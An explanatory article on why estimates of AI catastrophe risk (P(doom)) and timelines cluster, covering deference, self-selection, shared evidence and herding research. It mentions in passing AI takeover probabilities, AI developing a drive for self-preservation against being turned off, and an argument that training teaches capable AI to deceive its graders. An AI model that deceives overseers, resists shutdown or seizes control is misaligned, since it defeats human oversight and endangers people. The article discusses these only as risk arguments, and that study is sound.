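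Something like this has already happened. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had implied a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The group has also overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had been only about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised this figure to about 75%. Because the group publishes and scores its predictions, people who use its model can at least discover its errors, which they couldn't do with a private hunch.

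All these forecasts are about timelines, and their effect on P(doom) depends on the deadline. In Carlsmith's argument they affect only the first premise. Someone who became certain that the AI in question will exist by 2070 would raise the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. With a ten-year deadline, the effect can be much larger. If a person raises her estimate of the chance that such AI arrives in time from 20% to 80%, her P(doom) will quadruple even if she has learned nothing new about how dangerous it is.

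### From a shared model to a P(doom)

In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, a prominent AI safety researcher, answered another user's questions in the comments under the published results of the summit survey. Asked how long he expected it to take to get from early general AI to superintelligence, he said that the AI Futures Project's model was "pretty similar to my views". The user also asked how likely human extinction was within ten years. Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover in that time at about 35%, and said he mostly agreed with an article by his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would happen after a takeover.

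Greenblatt's guess was that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, and had about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction. Combining the two men's figures gives

$$0.35 \times 0.25 \approx 0.09,$$

or a 9% chance of extinction through a takeover in the next decade. (Greenblatt's 25% covers the 300 years after the takeover, so the extinction itself could come much later.)

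This is close to Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, but Shlegeris, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project shouldn't count as three independent sources for it. Greenblatt co-wrote a long policy scenario with the AI Futures Project in July 2026, and one of his private estimates went into the project's August forecast. Shlegeris did not say he took his views from either. He may have worked them out himself and then pointed to the nearest published version because that was quicker and clearer than writing a new explanation, but an outsider can't distinguish this from deference.

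In November, Shlegeris responded directly to the project's new forecast. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that he saw a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally. This outcome includes death and enslavement but also the side effects of a war, so the estimate isn't a P(doom) in the usual sense.

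### How much of a calculated estimate is deference

The forum author who arrived at 17.42% has published working that shows where deference came in. In 2025 the author debated the podcaster Liron Shapira, who uses a list of eleven claims called the "Doom Train". Shapira argues that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" or "Unaligned ASI will spare us" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The author assigned probabilities to the claims, which gave a 30.63% chance of doom.

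The author then multiplied this by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters saw little risk, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments seemed unworried:

$$0.3063 \times 0.75 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 \approx 0.0276.$$

The answer was 2.76%. The author called these multipliers Bayes factors, which should multiply odds, not probabilities. Applying them to the odds instead gives 3.8%. The author's follow-up post gives the 2025 figures as 37.5% before the discount and 3.38% after it, so the discount was the same, but the list of claims gave a somewhat different result.

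In 2026 the chain of claims gave 42.22%. This time the author ignored the developers, governments and failed predictions, and took a weighted average with 60% of the weight on a superforecaster median of 0.88%:

$$0.6 \times 0.88\% + 0.4 \times 42.22\% \approx 17.42\%.$$

Almost all of the fivefold increase came from changes in how much the author deferred, and to whom, not from new thoughts about AI. With the old discount, the 2026 chain would have given 3.8%. The superforecasters' 0.88% was also a forecast of a different event, the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

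A commenter on the first post noticed how much the discount mattered. Its three factors multiply to 0.09, so the final answer could not have exceeded 9%, whatever the author thought about the eleven claims. The commenter also suspected that the author would have chosen different factors if the chain had given a different result. The author admitted that they had expected an answer between 1% and 5% before starting, and that they found the match a little suspicious.

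Some of the author's deference was within individual steps of the estimate. The author had believed in short timelines since reading *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report. When estimating whether anyone can solve the problem of aligning superintelligence, the author leaned close to no but answered 20%, partly out of respect for the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A multi-step estimate like this looks like one person's reasoning but can contain several other people's opinions.

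### Beliefs that come in bundles

A person may also adopt from others a general picture of AI that influences every step. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with a background in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. He did not collect P(doom) figures, but answers to the statements tended to be correlated. People who thought catastrophic risks were overstated were also more likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. Those who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls the two outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

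The beliefs in each bundle are fairly loosely linked. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is also the weak correlation found between timelines and risk at the summit. But a small change in outlook can have a large effect if it applies to every step of an argument. If it raises the typical probability of a premise in Carlsmith's argument from 61% to 75%, the overall estimate rises from 5% to 18%. A person could make that change without hearing anyone's P(doom).

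Timelines show a similar pattern. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast faster improvement on particular tests. Epoch doesn't regard this as obvious, because someone could have long timelines for reasons unrelated to test scores.

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the research. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't. The gap could arise because people learn the arguments and find them convincing. It could equally arise because worried people read more about safety, or because newcomers pick up the vocabulary and the conclusions from the same friends.

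The survey is weak evidence about the AI safety community. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and the published averages imply that seven or eight respondents were safety researchers. Most of these came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. They almost unanimously rejected the idea of an easy off switch, but people from one fellowship have probably discussed it with each other.

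### When an argument works as testimony

People who adopt an outlook in this way will usually say that the arguments convinced them. But one of Clarke's commenters warned that when a trusted person gives technical reasons, people may in effect be taking that person's word for the conclusion.

Suppose Nadia hears a famous colleague explain that training rewards AI systems for looking good to their graders, so capable systems will learn to deceive people. She can see that the conclusion follows fairly well from the premise, but she can't easily check how often training has this effect, whether someone has already answered the argument, or what evidence the speaker left out, so she trusts the speaker on all of these. If ten people in the audience do the same, each will report their view as an independent impression, even though all ten views depend on the speaker's honesty and judgment.

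There is also a good case for Clarke's view that accepting a convincing argument is not deference. People learn almost all their arguments from others, so if that counted as deference, almost no belief would be independent. They can also examine an argument before deciding whether to accept it, which they can't do with a bare number. Thorstad, for example, read a long and careful case by a well-regarded author and reached an estimate 250,000 times lower than the author's.

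The same person can be moved by both an expert's arguments and the expert's standing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Paul Christiano in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano as seeing a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, unless development slows. The mathematician Olle Häggström shortened his timelines further after hearing the interview. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, goes through Christiano's reasons, but he also writes that Christiano's standing in the field gives his words "considerable weight". Few people could say how much of such a change came from the arguments and how much from the speaker's standing, and Häggström probably couldn't either.

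An experiment could test whether people are responding to an argument or deferring to the person who made it. Researchers would show one group an argument under a famous person's name, a second group the same argument without the name, and a third group only the famous person's conclusion. If the anonymous argument changes people's P(doom) almost as much as the named one, they are mostly responding to the reasons. They are mostly responding to the name if the anonymous argument has little effect and the conclusion alone has a large one. The researchers could also plant a serious error in the argument and see whether readers are less likely to notice it when they trust the author.

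In his survey, Field gave each person one of four short texts. The one by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, got the most favourable response. But the texts differed in both author and argument, so readers may have favoured Russell's because of his argument or because they respected him. None of the texts clearly changed anyone's views.

Future news will provide a rougher test, at least for timelines, of whether people accepted the AI Futures Project's reasoning or trusted Kokotajlo. If METR lowers its estimate of how much AI is speeding up research, people who accepted the reasoning should expect superhuman AI researchers later than they do now, while people who trusted Kokotajlo will wait for his view before changing theirs.

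## Other reasons why estimates might agree

People can hold similar estimates without having influenced one another. Someone who reads the arguments and concludes that AI poses almost no danger is unlikely to make a career of AI safety, so the field consists mostly of people whom the arguments alarmed. Their estimates would be high even if they had never spoken to each other.

### Who joins the field

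A made-up example shows how much self-selection can raise a field's average estimate. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments separately. Of these, 800 put the risk at 1%, 150 put it at 10% and 50 put it at 50%, so their average is 4.8%. One in a hundred of the least worried group then goes to work on AI safety, along with one in ten of the middle group and half of the most worried. These 48 people have an average estimate of 29%, six times the average among everyone who considered the question. Correcting for copied estimates would not close this gap, because the 48 people formed their estimates independently.

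Nuño Sempere, the forecaster whose 2023 essay questioned very high estimates, thought that arguments go through a similar filter. A small and able community has spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, and no community has put as much work into the case against. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics. Apologists have an answer ready for every common objection and feel they are winning, partly because far more people defend Christianity full time than try to refute it. A reader who puts the risk from AI at one in a million will probably do something else, and would give weak reasons if pressed on the spot. Years of work might produce much better reasons, but hardly anyone so unworried has a motive to do it.

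Sempere added that each newcomer tends to have different objections, which an advocate can answer one conversation at a time. The advocate may win every argument without anyone having weighed all the objections together.

A commenter replied that people in AI safety look for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do, and that the debate is now old, so a tenfold difference in effort between the two sides matters less because people are looking for the thousandth argument rather than the tenth. That is a fair reply about the general case for worry, but arguments about how current AI systems behave are much newer, and the imbalance could still matter there. Sempere's own estimate was around 10%, so he treated the filtering as a reason to distrust very high figures, not to dismiss the danger.

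People inside and outside the AI safety field can have very different timelines. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of the answers for when full automation becomes 50% likely ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Among attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, it ran from 2031 to 2036. The surveys were more than two years apart and defined the milestone differently, but Vasco Grilo, who compared them on the EA Forum, thought most of the gap came from asking different people.

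Sempere had noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried afterwards, which selection alone would not explain. He blamed social pressure, because he thought leaders there treat short timelines and high risk as the rational view. The commenter, who had also found the idea of AI killing everyone very strange, had a kinder explanation. Having friends to discuss it with had made it easier to weigh the arguments instead of dismissing them as science fiction. Nobody appears to have published people's estimates from before and after such a move, and even those would not distinguish between the two explanations.

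### When the evidence changes for everyone

Estimates can also move together because the world has changed. One example concerns timelines rather than estimates of catastrophe. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

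Patel attributes much of the change to AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research should suit these systems even better, because mathematicians care about new concepts as well as proofs, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a change improves a model, which they can test. Patel also cites METR's report on Anthropic, and OpenAI figures showing that the company's heaviest AI users among researchers went from using about $1,000 of AI a day to more than $7,000 over one summer.

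Anyone following AI could have seen most of this and drawn the same conclusion alone. Patel also changed his mind about a position he had defended in public. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he describes himself as one of the main people who had argued for the past year and a half that AI models lacked basic learning abilities, and that this held them back at work. If he had merely wanted to agree with friends, he could have done so earlier and with less embarrassment.

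Even so, Patel's new view is not fully independent evidence. He says he had been debating the question with people on and off the podcast, and he thanks Thomas Larsen for working with him on significant parts of the essay. Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project relied on the same METR report for its latest forecast. Treating Patel's view and the project's forecast as independent would count the METR report twice, and perhaps Larsen's judgment as well.

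People who share the same evidence can still disagree. Two weeks after the essay, Patel hosted a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who both follow AI progress closely. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

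People can also come to expect advanced AI sooner while their view of the danger stays almost unchanged. Paul Christiano's timelines are now very short, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. His older figure for an irreversibly damaged future was 46%. The two figures have different conditions, so their closeness proves little, but they don't suggest that much shorter timelines made him much more pessimistic about the outcome.

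If common evidence is the main cause, people with no ties to each other should revise their estimates at about the same time, just after news about AI. They should instead revise them after somebody prominent speaks, whether or not there is news, if the main cause is deference. METR published its report on 5 November 2026, Patel's essay followed on the 13th, and Christiano's interview came out the same month, which makes the two explanations very hard to separate.

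### Pressure on what people say

A person can also form an independent view and then report a different one. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. This is inefficient for society, but it can be rational for a manager whose career depends on a reputation for good judgment.

Suppose half of all forecasters are good judges, who always reach the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and the other half guess. Nobody, including the forecasters, knows who is who or what the answer is. Listeners who assume that two forecasters are each reporting their own judgment should raise the chance that the second is a good judge from 50% to 60% if the two agree, and lower it to 33% if they disagree. The second forecaster therefore has a reason to repeat what the first one said, even if her own evidence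 points the other way.

In most fields the truth eventually comes out and rewards people who were right when others were wrong. With P(doom) that could take decades, so listeners may have only a forecaster's agreement with respected people to judge her by. Scharfstein and Stein thought people would herd for this reason only if good judges had correlated evidence, but Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment* showed that Scharfstein and Stein's model produces herding without that condition, except in degenerate cases. Devenow and Welch (1996) write that a manager might "hide in the herd" so that nobody can evaluate her, or "ride the herd" to prove her quality.

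Forecasters may also gain by standing out. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares the two incentives. Suppose everyone starts by expecting AGI in 2040, and one forecaster has private evidence that points to 2028 and is as reliable as the shared starting point. Her honest forecast is the midpoint, 2034. If listeners assume she is honest, they can work backwards to her evidence, and they will later judge her by how close it was to the truth. She wants them to think her evidence pointed to 2034, her best guess, so she announces 2037. Listeners who understand this will stop taking her forecast at face value, and the paper shows that forecasts are then less precise but no longer biased.

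In a contest where only the most accurate forecaster wins, she should instead announce a date earlier than 2034. She is a little less likely to be right, but if she is, she will share the prize with fewer people. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2015) similarly argues that when the best forecaster gets most of the publicity, others may exaggerate on the off chance of being that person. Nobody will be declared the most accurate forecaster of P(doom), but a striking estimate gets attention immediately.

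People in AI safety have described pressure in both directions. One respondent to the anonymous August 2020 survey felt uneasy about answering honestly, for fear of making the community look weird. The respondent was giving 65% to things they expected reputable effective altruists to put at 10%, but gave their true figures anyway. In two conversations with people who might have been put off by high numbers, however, they unintentionally gave unusually low probabilities for advanced AI within ten years, and noticed afterwards.

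Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey, suspected this was common. He argued that people sound like sober scientists when they call a risk unlikely but worth attention, and like crackpots when they call it likely. He thought the same pressure had led scientists to understate the danger of COVID in early 2020.

People also misjudge what their colleagues think. Before seeing Bensinger's results, one forum user predicted that the median answer to his first question would be 10%. It was 20%, the same as the user's own answer. A second user's predictions were also much too low. Bensinger's failed prediction from 2017, by contrast, overstated his colleagues' worry. These are only three people, but they show how a group could understate its worry without anyone copying a number, if each member lowers her estimate to fit colleagues who are doing the same.

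Inside the community, pressure may push estimates up. Sempere felt that his friends expected him to simply accept Nate Soares's argument that multi-step estimates like Carlsmith's come out too low, though he wanted to give it only some weight. He also quoted a co-founder who had left the Center for Applied Rationality, a Bay Area organisation that taught reasoning skills, and who wrote that its workshops had a usually hidden aim of "luring people into being scared about AI risk". A commenter who had attended two of the workshops replied that neither had seemed dishonest.

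Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes conditions that could encourage such pressure. Researchers and funders often work in the same few buildings, and some live together or date one another. Much of the money comes from a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. The article warns that people in such a bubble may mistake groupthink for truth. But it gives no examples of anyone changing a P(doom) to please a funder, and it reports pressure in the opposite direction at AI companies. A former OpenAI researcher said that it was much easier for staff there to publish claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides.

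Funders have also paid people to disagree with them. In 2022 effective altruists held a contest for criticism of their movement, with $100,000 in prizes. The same year the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its views on AI, including its 15% estimate of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. FTX collapsed two months after the offer. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 and awarded $225,000. These prizes make it hard to believe that funders simply punish dissent, though people deciding what to say at work may care more about their next job than about an essay contest.

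### The dispute over the summit survey

Selection and pressure both came up in an argument over the 2026 summit. The organisers described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment under the published results that the process worked like an echo chamber. He wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because those people shared a set of ideas, told them to read memos by some of the people most central to those ideas, polled them, and presented the answers as the views of the field's leaders. He associated the ideas with effective altruism and two of its office hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford, and guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

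His main example was the risk that humans use AI to seize power. Several widely read memos by high-status people had urged the community to prioritize it, and most respondents then wanted more effort on it.

One of the organisers accepted that a summit on existential risk selects for people who worry about it, and that the agenda and some of the most popular memos had stressed human takeover. But the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at the start, and soon ranked the memos by attendees' votes. Memos on the risks from AI that obeys its users did well in the vote, while some that the organisers had promoted did not. The organiser lacked full data on timing but thought many attendees had probably answered before they engaged with the memos or saw the full agenda. The organiser thought Kulveit had pointed to a real effect but overstated it.

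Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought the organiser had missed Kulveit's point, which was about the kinds of worried people who had come. Ngo listed groups that care about existential risk but don't fit Kulveit's description, including MIRI, the campaigners who want to pause AI, academic machine-learning researchers and people at Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of Ngo's five groups had decent representation. Ngo thought that any event of this size would average the views of a few leading thinkers with those of many other people. He thought a better check than headcounts would be whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics from each group, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky from MIRI, and he guessed that the summit would get a middling score on that.

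The blogger titotal described a broader selection effect. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders, and people who worry about present-day harms from AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

Kulveit's complaint about the memos applies mainly to the questions about priorities. He did not say that the memos promoted a particular probability of extinction, and the answers to that question varied widely, which would be strange in an echo chamber. If the organisers recorded when each person answered, they could test this complaint by comparing the answers from before and after the memos went out. The complaints about invitations apply to every answer, since a different guest list could easily have produced a different median, and no analysis of the existing answers can test them.

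### The reflection problem

Economists face the same difficulty in explaining why people in a group behave alike. Manski (2006) distinguishes endogenous effects, in which people are more likely to do something because others in the group do it, from correlated effects, in which they act alike because they face similar circumstances. Deference on P(doom) would be an endogenous effect, and reading the same METR report would be a correlated one. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, used the term "reflection problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. Someone who knows nothing about mirrors has a similar problem when they see a person and a mirror image move together, because they cannot tell which is moving the other.

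A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Suppose people respond to the whole group's average instead of speaking in turn, with *D* again measuring deference, *x* a person's private view and *y* the stated estimate:

$$y_i = D\,\bar{y} + (1-D)\,x_i.$$

Averaging over the whole group gives

$$\bar{y} = \bar{x},$$

so the average is the same whether people defer heavily or not at all. The spread of the estimates is (1 − *D*) times the spread of the private views, but nobody has seen the private views. Close agreement could mean strong deference or similar opinions.

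Very wide disagreement is more informative. Answers at the summit were too spread out for attendees to have deferred heavily to the group's average. If everyone had moved halfway from their private views to that average (*D* = 0.5), the private views would need a standard deviation of 48 points, twice that of the published answers. That is impossible, because numbers between 0 and 100 that average 34, as these did, cannot have a standard deviation above about 47. Even *D* = 0.25 would require private views more spread out than numbers picked at random from 0 to 100.

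But attendees may not have deferred to the average attendee. If half had adopted the view of one very pessimistic thinker and the rest the view of a calmer one, the estimates would be widely spread and almost none would be independent. Manski proved that researchers cannot infer such influence unless they already know each person's reference group, meaning the people whose behaviour might influence them. Even that knowledge may not be enough if whatever puts people in a group also affects their behaviour directly, as pessimism would if it led people to work at MIRI.

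Economists often separate influence from selection by finding cases where chance put people into groups. If a fellowship in AI safety assigned its fellows to offices by lottery and asked for their P(doom) on the first and last days, any tendency for their estimates to move towards their officemates' could not come from selection. The fellows would still hear each other's arguments as well as their numbers, so the results would be better evidence of influence than of deference.

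### How researchers test financial analysts

Financial analysts publish forecasts of companies' earnings, and the companies later report the actual figures. In *Who herds?* (2006), Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati used those figures to test for herding with a method that works even when analysts share information.

Suppose the consensus forecast for a company's earnings is $1.00 a share and an analyst privately expects $1.20, with the outcome equally likely to fall above or below $1.20. If she reports $1.20, her forecast will be too high half the time. If she herds and reports $1.10, it will be too high less often, or 31% of the time assuming a bell curve and a typical error of 20 cents. Under the same assumptions, if she exaggerates and reports $1.30, it will be too high 69% of the time. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann, who applied the test to forecasts of new housing construction, explain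 it by the same principle, that an unbiased forecast should be too high half the time wherever the consensus is.

Write *F* for the forecast, *C* for the consensus at the time and *A* for the actual result. The test averages two probabilities:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[P(F > A \mid F > C) + P(F < A \mid F < C)\bigr].$$

A value of one half means no bias, a lower value means herding, and a higher value means anti-herding, where analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Averaging the two sides protects the test from surprises that affect everyone. If the whole industry does unexpectedly well, forecasts above the consensus overshoot less often and forecasts below it undershoot more often, and these two changes tend to cancel out. Analysts who agree because they read the same reports also pass the test, as long as each forecasts what she really expects.

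Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd. So did *Do German security analysts herd?*, in which about 60% of forecasts from 1994 to 2005 were either above both the consensus and the actual earnings or below both. Other methods have produced the opposite answer. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* looked at how the spread of forecasts changed when brokerages merged, and found strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd. *Do Analysts Herd?* studied recommendations to buy or sell shares. Prices moved more when an analyst's new recommendation moved away from the consensus than towards it, which suggests that investors expect herding and discount it. Recommendations come in a few broad categories, so they may reveal less of what analysts know than earnings forecasts do.

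The test of Bernhardt and colleagues cannot detect herding in P(doom) estimates, even in principle, because its result would always be one half, which indicates no herding. The test averages the probability that a forecast above the consensus is too high and the probability that a forecast below it is too low. Suppose the consensus is 25% and the century ends without a catastrophe, so that the outcome counts as 0%. Every forecast above the consensus was too high and none below it was too low, so the two probabilities are 1 and 0, and their average is one half. If the catastrophe happens, the probabilities swap and the average stays the same.

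Testing probabilities this way would require many events. If events happen half the time when people say 40% and the consensus is 25%, those people have been shading their estimates towards the consensus. A single catastrophe isn't enough to measure that frequency. Timelines suit the test a little better, because a date can fall between people's forecasts, but there is only one arrival of AGI to check them against. If AGI comes earlier than everyone predicted, the result will again be one half.

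### Evidence that doesn't need a catastrophe

Researchers could get some evidence of whether people are deferring to others without knowing whether a catastrophe will happen. They could record the estimates of a few hundred people every month, and compare how much the estimates change after a report with new measurements, like METR's, with how much they change after a famous person announces a number.

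Research on currency forecasts shows how such a study could mistake a shared response to news for herding. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, analysed predictions for nine currencies over about three decades, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters for each. When they tested whether forecasters revised towards the current consensus, 86% of cases suggested herding, but only 44% did when they used the previous consensus. A likely reason is that the current consensus already reflects the latest news, so anyone who responds to that news seems to be following the crowd. Tests that used the actual exchange rates pointed more often to anti-herding. A study of P(doom) could not check estimates against outcomes in this way, so it should at least compare each person's change with what colleagues had said before the news.

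If social pressure leads people to lower their estimates in public, their anonymous answers should be higher. The evidence is mixed. A forum user compared Bensinger's anonymous survey with about 15 earlier estimates, many of them public, and found that it was roughly the fourth highest, which fits this pattern. But three other anonymous surveys had produced lower averages than his. Bensinger suggested that some of his respondents might have been influenced by knowing that he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high, so pressure may affect even anonymous answers. It would be better for someone with no known view on the risk to ask the same people twice, once anonymously and once under their names.

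Because P(doom) can't yet be checked against an outcome, researchers could ask the same people to predict 50 quantities that will be known within a year, such as AI test scores and company revenues, after showing them the average of an earlier group's predictions. Bernhardt and colleagues' test would then work as it does for earnings, and would show who tends to shift their predictions towards a consensus. People who do so on test scores might well do it on P(doom) too. They might even do it more, since a forecaster who copies a bad P(doom) probably won't be caught, as they soon would be with next year's test scores.

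## What happens when people see each other's estimates

Nobody can check a P(doom) against the truth, but researchers can study herding on questions that have known answers. They ask people to guess in private, show them what others guessed, let them revise, and compare both sets of guesses with the right answer. Two well-known experiments of this kind led to nearly opposite conclusions.

### Guessing Swiss statistics

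The average of many separate guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses, because their errors partly cancel out. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested whether this still holds when people know each other's guesses. They put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them six questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered every question five times in a row. On two questions they saw none of the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everybody's answers. They earned money for getting close to the truth and nothing for agreeing, so their only reason to move towards the others' answers was that the others might know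 better.

When the students could see other answers, their guesses drew together, but the group's central estimate hardly improved. Lorenz and colleagues measured that estimate with the geometric mean, which suits guesses that are mostly low with a few enormous ones. For the murders, the plain average of the first guesses was 838 and the geometric mean was 174, while the true figure was 198. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, about one place further from the middle of the 12 ordered guesses than when students worked alone. Someone who consulted such a group would probably have trusted it more because its members agreed closely, even though there was less reason to. The students likewise became more confident after seeing other people's answers.

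The individual students did benefit, as a simple identity shows. If errors are squared, then for any set of guesses

$$\text{average individual error} = \text{error of the average} + \text{spread},$$

where the spread is the variance of the guesses. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140. Their average is 110, so its squared error is 100. The spread is 900, and the average individual error is 1,000. After seeing each other's guesses they move to 100 and 120. Both are now closer to the truth and the average individual error has dropped to 200, but their average is still 110. Moving towards one's colleagues on P(doom) could work in the same way. It may be a good policy for each person and still leave the community's average exactly as wrong as it was.

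Students may have started adjusting before they saw anyone else's estimates. Their first guesses were less spread out when they knew feedback would follow, mainly on the questions about crime. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people felt uneasy about being far from everyone else. A few students instead typed in absurdly large numbers to see how far they could push the group's average.

### Groups with and without a centre

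In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) suspected that the result depends on who can see whose estimates. They recruited people online, randomly assigned them to groups of 40, and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal, the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone answered once alone and then twice more.

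In 13 of the groups, each person was connected to four others and saw their average answer before revising. In another 13, arranged as a star, the person at the centre saw the average of the other 39, who saw only the centre's answer. People in eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The table gives the error of each group's average, measured in standard deviations of people's first answers.

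| Type of group | Error before | Error after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected to four others | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Control, no contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Star, centre pulled towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, centre pulled away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the evenly connected groups, the spread of answers fell by more than 40%, much as it had in Zurich, but here the average also became more accurate in 12 of the 13 groups. People whose first answers were further off tended to change them more, even after allowing for how far those answers were from their neighbours'. The better guessers mostly stuck to their first answers while the others moved towards them, which brought the group's average closer to the truth.

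Most people moved only part of the way from their own answer to their neighbours' average. Among those who ended up between the two, the typical person kept 63% of the weight on her own answer in the first revision and 74% in the second, which correspond to about 0.37 and 0.26 on the earlier model's deference measure *D*. Around 9% of revisions moved away from the neighbours, which looks like the anti-deference that one of Clarke's commenters described.

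The star groups depended on the person at the centre. Even if her first answer was inaccurate, it helped the group whenever it was on the same side of the group's average as the truth. This happened on 30 of the 57 questions where the others could see an answer from her, or about half. Over all 57 questions, the star groups improved slightly, by about 0.05 on the scale in the table. A central figure therefore isn't always bad for a group, but she makes its accuracy much less predictable. Past results wouldn't have helped the groups choose a better centre, because people who did well on one kind of question were hardly any more likely to do well on another.

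The average error of the people at the centre fell from 0.98 to 0.78, because they were the only ones who heard from everybody.

The two experiments disagree less than they seem to. The Zurich groups had no centre either, and their central estimate improved slightly, especially when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues put this down to luck with the questions. A few huge guesses pulled the plain average above most people's answers, and the truth was usually above them too, so students who moved towards the average were moving in the right direction. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* argues more generally that influence helps or harms depending on how the first answers are distributed.

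The same thing could happen with P(doom). At the 2026 summit the mean answer was 34% and the median 25%. If the organisers had shown attendees the mean and asked them to reconsider, most people would have had to raise their estimates to move closer to it. Whether that made the estimates better or worse would depend on whether the evidence supports a figure above 25%.

### Which kind of group AI safety is

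Clarke's survey suggests that the AI safety community is neither evenly connected nor arranged around a single centre, but has several centres. Respondents repeatedly named the same few people, and those people disagree with one another. The survey covered timelines, though, and nobody has mapped who listens to whom on P(doom). Such a map would have to include more than the famous names, because people also hear estimates from friends and officemates, who may have got them from someone else.

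Even an evenly connected community might not get the benefit that Becker and colleagues found, which arose because better guessers held on to their answers more firmly. People guessing the number of sweets in a jar probably have some sense of how good their guess is. But people who won't change their P(doom) may be the best informed, or they may have built a career or a reputation on their number. If firmness is unrelated to accuracy, the group will drift towards its most stubborn members even though they are no more likely to be right.

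### Four months of argument

The closest thing to such an experiment on P(doom) is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or general existential risk. Participants received background material that included earlier expert estimates where these existed, so other people's numbers could have influenced even their first, private forecasts.

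*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts, describes how participants made them. Participants first answered alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussing the questions. Finally, they saw other teams' forecasts and discussions and could revise again. The institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted other participants' forecasts well. Participants wrote more than five million words over the four months.

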